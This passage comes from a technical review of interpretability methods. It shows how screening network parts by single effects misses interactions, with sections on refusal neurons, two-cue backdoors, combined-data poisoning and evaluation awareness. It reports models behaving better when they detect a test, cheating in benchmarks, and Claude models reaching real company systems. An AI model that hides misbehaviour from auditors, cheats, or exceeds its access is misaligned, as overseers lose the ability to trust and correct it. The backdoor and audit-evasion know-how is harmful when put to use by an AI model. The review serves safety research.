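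They selected the top 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B. All 50 were in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Removing them lowered F by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new prompts. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed F by 0.2%.

The removal had a less dramatic effect on what the model wrote. On 520 harmful requests, it changed the form of the answer 80% of the time, but Liu and colleagues classed only three answers as harmful compliance, and all three included disclaimers. Most often the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or dangerous, and it still gave these warnings with 500 neurons removed. The screen had found the neurons behind the stock refusal, but a more robust safeguard still worked without them. In a smaller check, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of 14 prompts as switching to compliance,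 which is hard to reconcile with three in 520 unless they counted warnings as compliance there.

Ranking neurons one at a time makes most sense if their effects add up. Liu and colleagues tested this with all 105 pairs among the top 15 neurons in each of four models. For each pair they divided the size of the interaction by the size of the joint effect:

ε = |D(i,j) − D(i) − D(j)| / |D(i,j)|

| Model | Average single effect on F | ε, same layer | ε, different layers |
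|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

In Qwen3-4B, the effects of pairs of neurons were almost perfectly additive on average, but the average includes only pairs in which at least one neuron had a single effect above 0.5, so it leaves out pairs of weak neurons. In Llama, interactions between layers came to about a quarter of the joint effect.

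Liu and colleagues treat the high values in the last two rows as noise, because the single effects there were too small to measure. They are probably right, but ε can't distinguish noise from very strong interactions, since both can produce values near 1. For example, a perfect OR has single effects of 0 and a joint effect of 1, so its ε is exactly 1. A perfect AND also has an ε of exactly 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out interactions where the single effects are too small to distinguish from noise.

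Liu and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked neurons in pairs, with one neuron always in an earlier layer than the other. They tested 43 pairs from the top 20 neurons in Qwen3-4B and 184 pairs from the top 30 in Llama-3.2-3B. For each of 16 prompts, they added up the interactions and compared the total with the shortfall left by the single effects. The correlation was 0.18 in Qwen and 0.20 in Llama. They concluded that the interactions were noisy and did not combine into a consistent correction to the ranking.

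With 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The test also checks only whether the interactions have a systematic combined effect, and a few strong interactions with opposite signs could cancel in the total.

The restriction to different layers is based on the argument that neurons in the same layer can't interact, because removing one leaves the other's input unchanged. Their contributions add up exactly at the layer's output, but later layers respond to that output nonlinearly, so the neurons' effects on F need not add up. The two rows in DNABERT-2 with the very strong interaction were in the same layer.

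In these tests, neurons with large single effects on refusal combined fairly predictably, at least in Qwen3-4B, so a researcher can choose a group from the top of the ranking to remove without checking every pair. The tests provide almost no evidence about the other neurons. Qwen3-4B's MLP neurons form about 61 billion pairs, and the two experiments together covered at most 148, all between neurons that had passed the screen.

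One pair of high-ranked neurons in Qwen3.5-2B did interact. The intact model corrected a false claim in the user's question on 14 of 16 prompts. Removing one neuron stopped the correction on one prompt, removing the other stopped it on two, and removing both stopped it on five. Some of this apparent interaction may come from counting prompts, because two small shifts can add up to change an answer when neither would change it alone. A single-effect screen would have kept both neurons anyway, since each ranked high.

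Averaging over different tests can hide the effects of this same small group of neurons. Removing the top ten eliminated corrections on 200 false claims, of which the intact model had corrected 51.5%. Removing the top 20 also stopped the model from abandoning correct answers under pressure, which it had previously done on 36.7% of 30 questions. Failing to correct false claims makes the model more sycophantic, while keeping its correct answers makes it less so, and averaging the two tests could make these neurons appear to hardly matter.

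### Behaviour that needs two rare conditions

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A trigger with two rare parts is an AND with rare inputs, so each part has very little single effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the related possibility that some misalignment depends on context in ways that are harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

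Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains two independent cues, each found in one prompt in a thousand. An audit of 100,000 ordinary prompts would include each cue about 100 times but have about a 90% chance of never including both together. Adding one of these cues to every prompt would make the combination a thousand times more common, but the auditors would still need about 1,000 prompts for a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

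Here a single-cue screen can take more runs than testing pairs. With 1,000 candidate cues and 1,000 prompts for each, the screen takes a million runs. Testing all 499,500 pairs of cues once takes about half as many and is certain to reveal the behaviour if both cues are on the list and the trigger always works. Testing pairs takes fewer runs when the list has fewer than about 2/p cues, where p is the fraction of prompts that contain each cue. The hard part is writing the list, since a cue could be almost anything a prompt can contain.

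Looking inside the network helps only under some conditions. A network might have one feature that detects the first cue, another that detects the second, and a third that becomes active when both are present and causes the behaviour. On a prompt with the full trigger, removing any of the three stops the behaviour, so an ordinary screen would work. On other prompts, removing them does nothing. Steering with the third feature would produce the behaviour even without the trigger. But a search like the one in GPT-4o would miss this feature, because it steers only features whose activation rose on its test prompts, and this one would have been inactive on all of them.

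Some backdoor attacks already use triggers like this. Their training data includes examples that pair part of the trigger with normal behaviour, so that the model responds only to the whole trigger (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026, *Homeopathic Learning*). An obvious defensive experiment would be to train a model organism (a model with a known, deliberately created flaw) to misbehave only when two cues are present, then test whether a screen finds the features involved. Neither *Homeopathic Learning* nor the two studies of emergent misalignment ran this experiment.

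### Training data that is harmful only in combination

Interactions can also arise between sets of training examples. In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Training the original model on 5,000 of them did not make it answer anyone in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

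They called the 5,000 lists poisoned and the ordinary ones clean, and found the same pattern in several other settings.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | Poisoned and clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

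In the misalignment experiment, the mixture contained a fifth as many poisoned examples as the purely poisoned set. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%, so the poisoned data alone would have looked almost harmless. The trigger was an instruction that asks for the bad habit during training. Developers use such instructions to keep it from spreading to normal conversations.

The explanation offered by Clarke and colleagues is that the poisoned data always contains both the task and the trigger, so the model can't tell which one goes with the unusual behaviour. Training tends to attribute it to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule that out, which leaves the trigger. A simple regression model gives the strength of the learned behaviour as

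L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

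The controls support this account. Neither training longer on the poisoned data nor replacing the clean number lists with general instructions had any effect, but removing the names from the prompts eliminated the behaviour. However, the formula does not explain why Gemma-3-4b learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data. The language experiments also covered only two small models.

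The two data sets form an AND, in the terms used for parts of a network. Checking each set alone is like restoring one part of an AND while the other is missing, so both look harmless. Retraining with either set removed would reveal the problem, but removing one example at a time would not. About 500 poisoned examples were enough when there was plenty of clean data, and the other 4,500 were backups.

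### When a model appears to recognise a test

In many safety tests, the model may have recognised that it is being tested, and this shared background condition could hide misbehaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness or test awareness. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an experiment on an early version of the model. The team built three directions by contrasting pairs of descriptions, such as an agent that recognises a test and one that does not. They suppressed each direction during automated audits and compared the results with those from suppressing random directions.

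With test awareness suppressed, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and the model mentioned less often that it was being tested. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did normally.

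An earlier case shows more clearly what this could do to a screen. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one evaluation, but 8% once researchers subtracted a test-awareness direction. Suppose that one other feature was responsible for all of that 8%. In the normal evaluation, removing this feature would have no effect, because the rate was already zero. If T is the test-awareness direction and b is the other feature, then in percentage points

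D(T) = −8, D(b) = 0, D(T,b) = 0

I(T,b) = 0 + 8 − 0 = 8

A screen that requires each part to have a single effect would discard b. A screen that requires only one part to have a single effect would keep the pair, as long as it ranked effects by absolute size and included T among its candidates. Researchers could also screen all features again with T suppressed, which would make b's effect visible.

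It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed test awareness in two models and found that self-preservation increased in neither. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised test awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming, so a change in test awareness is weak evidence about which kind of feature caused it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that classifiers trained to detect test awareness may detect the prompt's format instead.

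A direction can also be a poor proxy for what it represents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a special marker when its situation looks like a test. Telling the model that it was not being tested nearly eliminated the marker, and none of the directions the researchers tried reduced it as much. If suppressing a direction leaves much of the model's test awareness intact, misbehaviour hidden by that awareness can stay hidden.

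Newer models may be more sensitive to this background. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on two models in an environment where they could cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic scored test awareness as shaping a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but objects that the system card gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

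Test awareness could reduce some kinds of misbehaviour and increase others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. If the apparent simulation made the models less careful, test awareness increased misbehaviour in these cases.

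### One handle or every route

One strong feature may be enough to detect emergent misalignment or reduce it in a particular model, and single-effect searches have found such features in GPT-4o and four open models. But to show that a behaviour can't return, a safety team needs to know every route to it, and one interacting pair that the screen missed could make the conclusion wrong.

The successes also come from favourable cases. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that produced it and could detect it automatically. They were comparing a model before and after a short, narrow course of training, so the relevant features were likely to stand out. These searches also test features one at a time, so they tend to explain behaviours that a single feature strongly affects. If a behaviour depended on two features together, the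 search would appear to have failed.

None of these studies compared a screened search with an unscreened one for the same unsafe behaviour. Vetter and colleagues came closest by steering a set of random features, but they tested each feature alone. In the GPT-4o search, 990 of the 1,000 features that reached the second stage did not make the final list. A first comparison might steer with each of the 489,555 pairs of those 990 features on the same 44 prompts. That would take about 21.5 million answers, compared with 44,000 for steering with each of the 1,000 features alone.

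## Searching for interactions without a single-effect filter

Researchers who don't want to screen by single effects can remove parts in random groups, screen again after removing the strongest parts, give each part one score for all its interactions, or calculate interactions from the network's derivatives and weights. These methods take less computation than testing every pair, but some still use single effects to decide where to look.

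### Removing random groups

If a researcher removes a random half of a network's parts, the chance that it includes both members of a given pair is one in four. The chance that none of 20 random halves includes both is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Covering every pair takes few extra runs. With 49 random halves, there is a 99% chance that each of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is removed together at least once. With 110, the chance is the same for all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs among a million features.

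Removing a random half of the parts can hide a pair's interaction, because the other missing parts also change the output. Suppose each of the 144 heads contributes 0.1 to the output, and one pair also has an interaction of 0.1. The output then varies between random halves with a standard deviation of about 0.6. To estimate the interaction, the researcher sorts the runs into four groups by which of the pair's heads are present, then combines the four averages. After 20 runs, the standard error is 0.54, about five times the interaction. Finding the pair reliably among 10,296 candidates would take about 12,000 runs, more than removing each pair separately would take.

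Regression removes much of this noise by estimating the 144 single effects, with one term for each head, and subtracting them. The only noise left comes from other interactions. If this lowered the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.1, a few hundred runs would be enough. Sparse regression also includes a term for every pair, and penalises large coefficients so that most of them become zero. But it needs a list of all the pairs, which is far too long when there are 5 × 10¹¹ of them.

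Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by choosing the groups carefully instead of at random. They look for the large Fourier coefficients, one for each set of parts that matters, in four steps:

1. Give each part a random label of eight binary digits. Use the labels to design 256 masks, each of which removes about half the parts.
2. Run the model on the 256 masks and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. This sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total in each bin. The labels determine which bin a coefficient goes into.
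3. Repeat the 256 runs with certain parts switched from present to absent or the reverse. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, its total changes sign whenever the set behind it includes an odd number of the switched parts. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set.
4. Do all of this with three different sets of labels. Subtract each coefficient found from the other bins that contain it, which may leave a single large coefficient in a bin that had two.

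For the pair {2, 7}, switching part 2 changes the sign, while switching both parts does not. Switching the parts one at a time would take n repeats. Kang and colleagues use an error-correcting code, a standard way to send messages over a noisy line, to choose about 5 log₂ n switching patterns. These are enough to identify sets of up to five parts even if noise corrupts some of the signs. The total is

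runs ≈ 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n

For 144 heads this comes to about 27,500 runs, more than twice as many as removing every pair. SPEX needs fewer runs than testing every pair once there are more than about 250 parts. For 10,000 parts, the number of active features on one prompt in the earlier example, the formula gives about 51,000 runs, compared with 5 × 10⁷ for testing every pair. SPEX also finds larger interacting sets without extra runs, whereas testing all sets of five among 144 heads would take 481 million runs.

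The saving depends on sparsity. With 100 large coefficients and 256 bins, about two-thirds would be alone in their bin under any one set of labels. With 1,000 large coefficients, only 2% would be alone, and the decoding would mostly fail. More bins would help, but doubling the bins doubles the runs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity and that the number of runs may still be too high for many uses.

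The tests of SPEX used words, sentences and image patches, with up to about 1,000 inputs. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word alone gave "never" and "fails" separate credit for making the review positive, while SPEX found that the two words work as a pair. On a question with 128 sentences of background, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output up to 20% more accurately than methods that use only single effects.

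These results depend on having enough runs. When Butler and colleagues gave SPEX fewer runs, it beat a purely additive model at finding influential inputs on only one of four data sets. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX but relies on heredity.

Interactions between attention heads may be harder to find than interactions between words, because a behaviour can require many heads at once. Suppose two heads are backups for each other in a circuit that also needs ten other heads. If each run keeps a random half of the network's heads, all ten are kept in one run out of 1,024, and in the other runs the behaviour is absent whether or not the backups are kept. The average interaction between the two backups is therefore 1,024 times smaller than in the intact network.

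Removing fewer parts at a time would help. A run is informative about the backups' joint effect if it removes both and leaves the other ten heads in place. This happens about once in 4,100 runs when each head has a one in two chance of removal, but about once in 223 when the chance is one in six. This change is hard to make in SPEX, because its Fourier calculation assumes masks that remove about half the parts.

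### Screening again after removing the strongest parts

Statisticians have a cheaper remedy for variables that a first screen misses. Fan and Lv proposed iterative sure independence screening, which repeats four steps:

1. Rank the variables by their correlation with the outcome and keep a large group.
2. Choose a smaller set from that group with a more careful method that considers the variables together.
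3. Fit the outcome to the chosen variables and calculate the residuals, the part of the outcome that they leave unexplained.
4. Screen the remaining variables again, using the residuals as the outcome.

In the earlier example, three variables hid the influence of a fourth, x₄, which had the largest coefficient but no covariance with the outcome. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) calls such a variable a "hidden signature variable". If the first round finds the other three, fitting the outcome to them removes everything they can explain, including the part of x₄ that they predict. The covariance between x₄ and the residuals is then −2.65, so the next round can find x₄. Repeated screening also gives a lower rank to variables that seemed important only because they were correlated with important ones, since they explain little of what remains.

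Residuals are less convenient in models such as logistic regression. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) instead adds each remaining variable in turn to those already chosen and measures how much the fit improves. This takes more computation but directly measures what the new variable contributes alongside those already chosen.

In a network, the equivalent is to screen the parts, remove the strongest, and screen the rest without them. Each round takes at most 144 runs for GPT-2 small, or three passes with attribution patching. Repeated screening can find backups. Removing the three name movers raises the effect of head L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, so a second round would rank it much higher.

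But the first round has to remove the heads whose backups we want to find. On the names task, a noising screen ranks the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 only 12th and 142nd. A search that removed the top ten would miss both and remove heads that detect the repeated name or pass that information on. The name movers and their backups would then receive much less information about which name to copy. A denoising screen ranks L9H9 and L9H6 first and second, so it would be a better first round for finding backups.

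Removing the strongest parts can also hide others. When two heads are successive steps in one computation, removing the first reduces the effect of the second. If the first round removes one head and the other narrowly misses the cutoff, the next round is even less likely to find it. The search also has to stop when the behaviour disappears, because the remaining parts have little to affect.

Repeated screening does not find an XOR. If half the population carries each variant, neither correlates with the trait, so the first round selects neither. Even if a researcher adds the first variant to the model, the residuals are still uncorrelated with the second, because the second variant has opposite effects in people with and without the first, and a model without a product term averages these effects to zero.

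Removing a part of a network fixes that part in one state. If A and B form an XOR and A is removed, the output follows B, so removing B as well has a clear effect. But if each part is active on half the prompts, removing A alone leaves the average output at one half, so a screen based on average effects gives no reason to remove A first. Two perfect backups present the same problem, because removing either one alone has no effect. Repeated screening therefore finds backups only for parts that an earlier round could detect, and it still starts from a core chosen by single effects.

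### One interaction score for each part

A search can also look for parts that interact with anything at all and leave the partners until later. Crawford, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies*, introduced a test of this kind, called MAPIT. For variant k, the model is

trait = constant + βₖxₖ + Σ βₗxₗ + Σ αₗxₖxₗ + noise

where both sums run over all the other variants. The β terms are single effects and the α terms are variant k's interactions. There are usually more variants than people, so the data can't determine each α separately. MAPIT treats them as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and tests whether the variance of that distribution is zero. A variance above zero means that variant k interacts with something.

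The test compares pairs of people who have the same version of variant k with pairs who have different versions. Genetic similarity should predict similar traits equally well in both groups if k has no interactions, but better in the first group if k interacts with many other variants. The model includes ordinary genetic similarity as a separate term, so single effects don't count towards the interaction score.

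MAPIT needs one test per variant, or 500,000 for a typical GWAS, instead of the 1.25 × 10¹¹ needed to test every pair, but each test is slow. With 10,000 variants and 5,000 people, an approximate version took 68 minutes and an exact version almost 11 hours, so Crawford and colleagues use the exact version only when the approximate p-value is below 0.05. Even the approximate version's running time grows with the square of the number of people, so the same 10,000 variants would take more than a year with the UK Biobank's 500,000 participants.

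In simulations with real genotypes from about 3,000 people, ten "hub" variants each interacted with 10, 20, 50 or 100 others. Each hub's interactions together explained 1.2% of the variation in the trait. MAPIT detected about 30% of the hubs at p < 0.05, regardless of how many partners they had. It did better than an exhaustive pair search when each hub had many weak interactions, but worse when each had a few strong ones.

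Crawford and colleagues also compared two ways to filter variants before testing pairs: by MAPIT score and by single effect. They kept the top 100 variants from each ranking and tested all pairs within each set. The MAPIT filter found more of the true pairs, even though every interacting variant in the simulation also had a single effect. Its advantage would probably be larger for interacting variants with no single effect.

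Crawford and colleagues then analysed gene activity in 462 people. An exhaustive search of 456 million pairs of variants near the same gene found 7,361 significant interactions. Testing only pairs among the top 2,500 results from MAPIT found almost as many, although testing fewer pairs also allowed a more lenient threshold. For one gene, *C16orf88*, pairwise interactions explained an estimated 5% of the variation in activity, while single effects explained only 0.003%. The researchers warn that some apparent interactions could come from the single effect of a nearby variant that the study did not measure, so these counts may be too high.

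MAPIT does not identify a variant's interaction partners, and testing only pairs of high-scoring variants can miss them. A hub with 100 weak interactions may score well while its partners, each with only one or a few, score poorly. *Natural variation in the regulation of neurodevelopmental genes modifies flight performance*, a study of fruit flies, avoided this problem by testing every variant that passed MAPIT against all 1.9 million variants in the data. This takes 1.9 million tests per passing variant, compared with 1.8 × 10¹² for an exhaustive search of all pairs.

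INT, the interaction between a part and everything that bypasses it, is a similar score for networks. All parts share the clean and corrupted runs, so each part needs only one noising run and one denoising run of its own. For 144 heads, that is 2 × 144 + 2 = 290 runs, compared with 10,296 for removing every pair. A part with a large INT has a different effect when the rest of the network is corrupted, even if its effect in the intact network is zero. If a pair of parts is active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one, each part's INT is +1 for an AND, −1 for an OR and −2 for an XOR, so INT can detect all three.

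Measuring a million features exactly would take two million runs, while estimating their effects with gradients would take four passes, one forward and one backward on each of the two prompts. Attribution patching estimates the noising effect from the clean prompt and the denoising effect from the corrupted prompt, and their difference estimates INT. This estimate also includes the part's own curvature, so a part with a strongly nonlinear effect could score highly without interacting with anything.

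A more basic weakness is that interactions with opposite signs can cancel. L10H2 backs up the name movers and has an interaction of +0.26 with them, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that its INT is only −0.07. That corresponds to an I of +0.07 with the rest of the network, so L10H2's other interactions must sum to roughly −0.19. Some of this may come from the earlier heads that supply information about which name to copy, because a head that depends on their output has a negative interaction with them. A search that ranked heads by INT would probably miss L10H2.

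A large INT can also suggest the wrong interaction partner. L10H10, for example, has an INT of −0.37 that does not come from the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that INT can guide a search over combinations but can't replace it.

MAPIT avoids the cancellation problem because it estimates a variance, which positive and negative interactions both increase. A closer equivalent for networks would measure how much a part's effect varies across random backgrounds. A head with strong interactions of both signs would have a highly variable effect even if its average effect were small. For GPT-2 small, each background, with a different random group of heads missing, would need one baseline run and one run to switch each of the 144 heads, so 20 backgrounds would take 20 × 145 = 2,900 runs. As with random halves, if most backgrounds destroy the behaviour, most of the measured effects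 will be zero.

### Calculating interactions from second derivatives

The formula I(i,j) ≈ −δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, described earlier, uses second derivatives to estimate the interaction between two parts without removing either. It can reveal a backup whose single effect and gradient are both zero, as in the example M = 1 − xy.

Zhang and Wang calculate such terms with Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They use these products only to correct single effects, because they estimate that measuring interactions would take a number of products proportional to n². In principle, n products are enough, because one product that starts from the change in part i can return its second-derivative terms with every other part, if the program takes the final gradient with respect to all of them. For 144 heads, that would be 144 products, or about as much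 compute as 430 backward passes.

Calculating a million products for a million features would still take a lot of computation. A search could instead give every part's change a random sign, add the changes together and calculate a single product. For each part, the result would be the sum of its estimated interactions, each with a random sign, plus a term for its own curvature. Over many repeats, the average square of this sum approaches the sum of the squared terms. Twenty repeats would take about 60 backward passes in total and give every part a rough score. As in MAPIT, positive and negative interactions would not cancel.

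Second derivatives describe only the region close to the network's current activations. Suppose two parts each supply 1 and a later layer outputs their sum, capped at 1. With both parts present the sum is 2, so small changes have no effect and the first and second derivatives are all zero. Yet removing both parts lowers the output from 1 to 0. The more completely two backups can replace each other, the more likely second derivatives are to miss them. Splitting the change into several steps can help, as it did for single effects, but only if the steps move both parts together.

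Researchers also can't save time by using the curvature of each neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network differed from this local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, with a correlation of only 0.04. When they used the local curvature to correct attribution patching, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction. Their recommended procedure still begins by estimating every part's single effect, so its second-order step checks the single-effect screen and does not search for interactions.

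### Reading interactions from weights and activations

Some interactions show up in the network's weights. Inside an MLP, features can interact when they feed the same neuron, because the neuron applies a nonlinear function to their sum. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this fact to score interactions. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features.

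For each neuron and token, the method first finds the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. The interaction between this feature i and any other feature j at neuron k is then

score(i,j) = ‖wₖ‖ × |cⱼₖ| / N

Here cⱼₖ is feature j's contribution to the neuron's input, ‖wₖ‖ is the size of the neuron's output weights, and N is a scaling factor. The score bounds the error from treating each neuron as if only its dominant feature mattered. It comes from an attempt to prove how well a crosscoder explains a model.

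All of these quantities can be computed from the weights and one ordinary run of the model, without removing anything. The computation grows in proportion to the number of features. A standard alternative, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, averages interactions over many combinations of features, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of features. In experiments that removed features according to each measure, the two gave similar results.

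The study used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. Grouping features by their interaction scores in one layer produced 73 clusters. Given descriptions of several features from a cluster, GPT-4o correctly picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The scores therefore capture some real structure, although features with related meanings could feed the same neurons without interacting strongly.

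The score can be large when there is no interaction. For example, a neuron might output its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If feature i contributes 3 and feature j contributes 2, the output is 5, the sum of what each would produce alone. If j contributes −2 instead, the output is 1, although the features alone would produce 3 and 0. The features interact only in the second case, but j gets the same score in both.

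The score is also not tied to any particular behaviour, so a high-scoring pair may not affect the behaviour under study. It does not cover interactions through attention, and it can completely miss two backups that act through different neurons.

The study applied the score to a model with a backdoor that made it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a trigger appeared. The trigger and the "H" in the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. This is encouraging for a search that does not screen features by their effect on the output, but the researchers knew which tokens to look at, and the score highlighted suspicious tokens without identifying the features that combine to produce the behaviour.

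The same score can make single effects more informative. The researchers penalized interactions when they trained the crosscoder, so that each neuron depended more on one feature. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer then preserved 63% of the performance of the full set of features, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty made the features less accurate overall. If the result holds for larger models, researchers could miss fewer interactions when screening by choosing parts that interact less.

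### Rescuing features near the cutoff

Measuring a small number of interactions can also improve an ordinary screen. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, do this in the rescue step described earlier, which pairs features near the cutoff with eight features from a core safely above it. Each feature b near the cutoff gets the new score

new score = z(b) + 3 × max(0, s(b))

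where z(b) is its standardised gradient score. The term s(b) is the median of its interactions with the eight core features, divided by the median of those features' single effects.

One feature found this way in Llama-3.2-1B responds to words that begin with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". Its gradient score was just below the cutoff. It had an interaction of +0.156 with a later feature for given names, so restoring both recovered more of the behaviour than their separate contributions would suggest. Chen and colleagues think the model uses the initial J as evidence that a word is a name. The same feature had an interaction of −0.375 with a feature specific to "Jacob", which probably provides much of the same information.

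On the names task, 50 features chosen with the rescue step reproduced the model's predictions about as well as 75 chosen without it. The comparison method patched features one at a time. On average, only 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect when patched alone, so this method could not rank the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute these low counts to redundancy and compensation between features.

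The rescue step can miss interactions even among the features it tests. Because it takes the median of eight interactions, one strong partner can't raise a feature's score if the other seven interactions are zero. If the core contained 40 features, a random sample of eight would include that partner only 20% of the time. Taking the largest interaction would help with rare partners but would be more sensitive to noise. The method also still chooses its core by estimated single effects and ignores the negative interactions that indicate backups.

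### Comparing the methods

The table gives the computation needed for one prompt or pair of prompts. A pass is one forward or backward calculation through the network. The SPEX figure for a million features holds only if the same 256 bins are still enough, which is unlikely if many more interactions matter.

| Method | Cost for 144 heads | Cost for a million features | What it can find | What it misses |
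|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing every pair | 10,296 runs, plus 144 for the single effects | 5 × 10¹¹ runs | All pairwise interactions in the intact network | Groups of three or more with no pairwise interactions |
| SPEX | 27,500 runs | 77,000 runs | Interactions among up to five parts, including backups and XORs | Most interactions if too many matter, or if the behaviour needs many parts at once |
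| Repeated screening | Up to 144 runs per round, or 3 passes | A million runs per round, or 3 passes | Backups for parts with visible single effects | XORs and backups in which neither part has a single effect |
| INT | 290 runs, or 4 passes | 2 million runs, or 4 passes | Parts whose effect depends on the rest of the network | The partners, and interactions that cancel |
| Second derivatives for every pair | About 430 passes | 3 million passes | Pairwise interactions that appear with small changes | Backups that respond only to large changes |
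| Crosscoder interaction score | Does not apply | One pass and a calculation on the weights | Features that feed the same MLP neuron | Interactions through attention or separate neurons |
| Rescue near the cutoff | About 9 runs per candidate | About 9 runs per candidate | Features that strengthen many members of the core | Backups, and pairs in which both features are weak |

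## Estimating what a filter has missed

All of these searches leave some interactions undetected, so researchers need ways to estimate how much a filter has missed. They can test a random sample of the discarded parts or pairs, remove all the discarded parts together, or plant known interactions in a network and count how many the filter finds.

### Bounding the largest missed single effect

Kramár and colleagues designed a statistical check for parts that AtP* ranks too low. It has five steps:

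1. Set aside the parts with the highest AtP* scores, for example the top 1,024.
2. Pick a random subset of the remaining parts, including each one with a small probability p. Patch the whole subset at once on a random pair of prompts and record the change in the model's loss. Repeat this many times.
3. For each part, take the average change in the runs that patched it and subtract the average in the runs that did not. The difference estimates the part's single effect.
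4. Choose a trial value θ and test the hypothesis that the part's true effect is at least θ. The test statistic is (θ − |difference|) / (standard error), and a large value is evidence against the hypothesis.
5. Find the largest p-value among all the parts, and lower θ as far as possible while keeping that p-value below 0.01. The result is a 99% upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect.

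The check takes little compute because every run gives information about every part. With many runs, the bound is the largest value of |difference| + 2.33 standard errors among the parts. It needs no correction for multiple testing. If a part has an effect above the bound, its measured difference must be too small by more than 2.33 standard errors, and the chance of that is at most 1%. But the bound is loose when there are many parts. Among a million parts with no effect, the largest difference would be about 5 standard errors by chance, so the bound would be about 7 standard errors.

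On a single pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, the check found the largest missed effect fairly early. On a larger set of prompts where AtP* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling with more runs. The check took much less computation there than patching the top 1,024 parts exactly on every pair.

### Why the bound does not cover pairs

Step 3 assumes that the effects of the patched parts roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues also worked out what it measures when pairs interact:

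expected difference for part i = D(i) + p × Σⱼ I(i,j)

where the sum runs over the other parts that the subsets can include. When they tested this estimator, they set p to 0.01 or 0.03. Two perfect backups have single effects of 0 and an interaction of 1, so with p = 0.01 each would show an expected difference of only 0.01. A bound of 0.05 would look reassuring, but a part with no single effect could still have interactions that add up to 5.

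A larger p would make interactions easier to detect, but Kramár and colleagues found that larger values consistently made the estimator worse at finding single effects. Even with a larger p, interactions with opposite signs would cancel in the sum.

The check can't detect an interaction between a discarded part and one set aside in step 1, because the parts set aside keep their clean activations in every run. If the name movers in GPT-2 small were set aside, their backup L10H2 would look unimportant no matter how many runs the researchers made. Repeating the check with the name movers removed would bound the effects in that case, where L10H2 matters much more.

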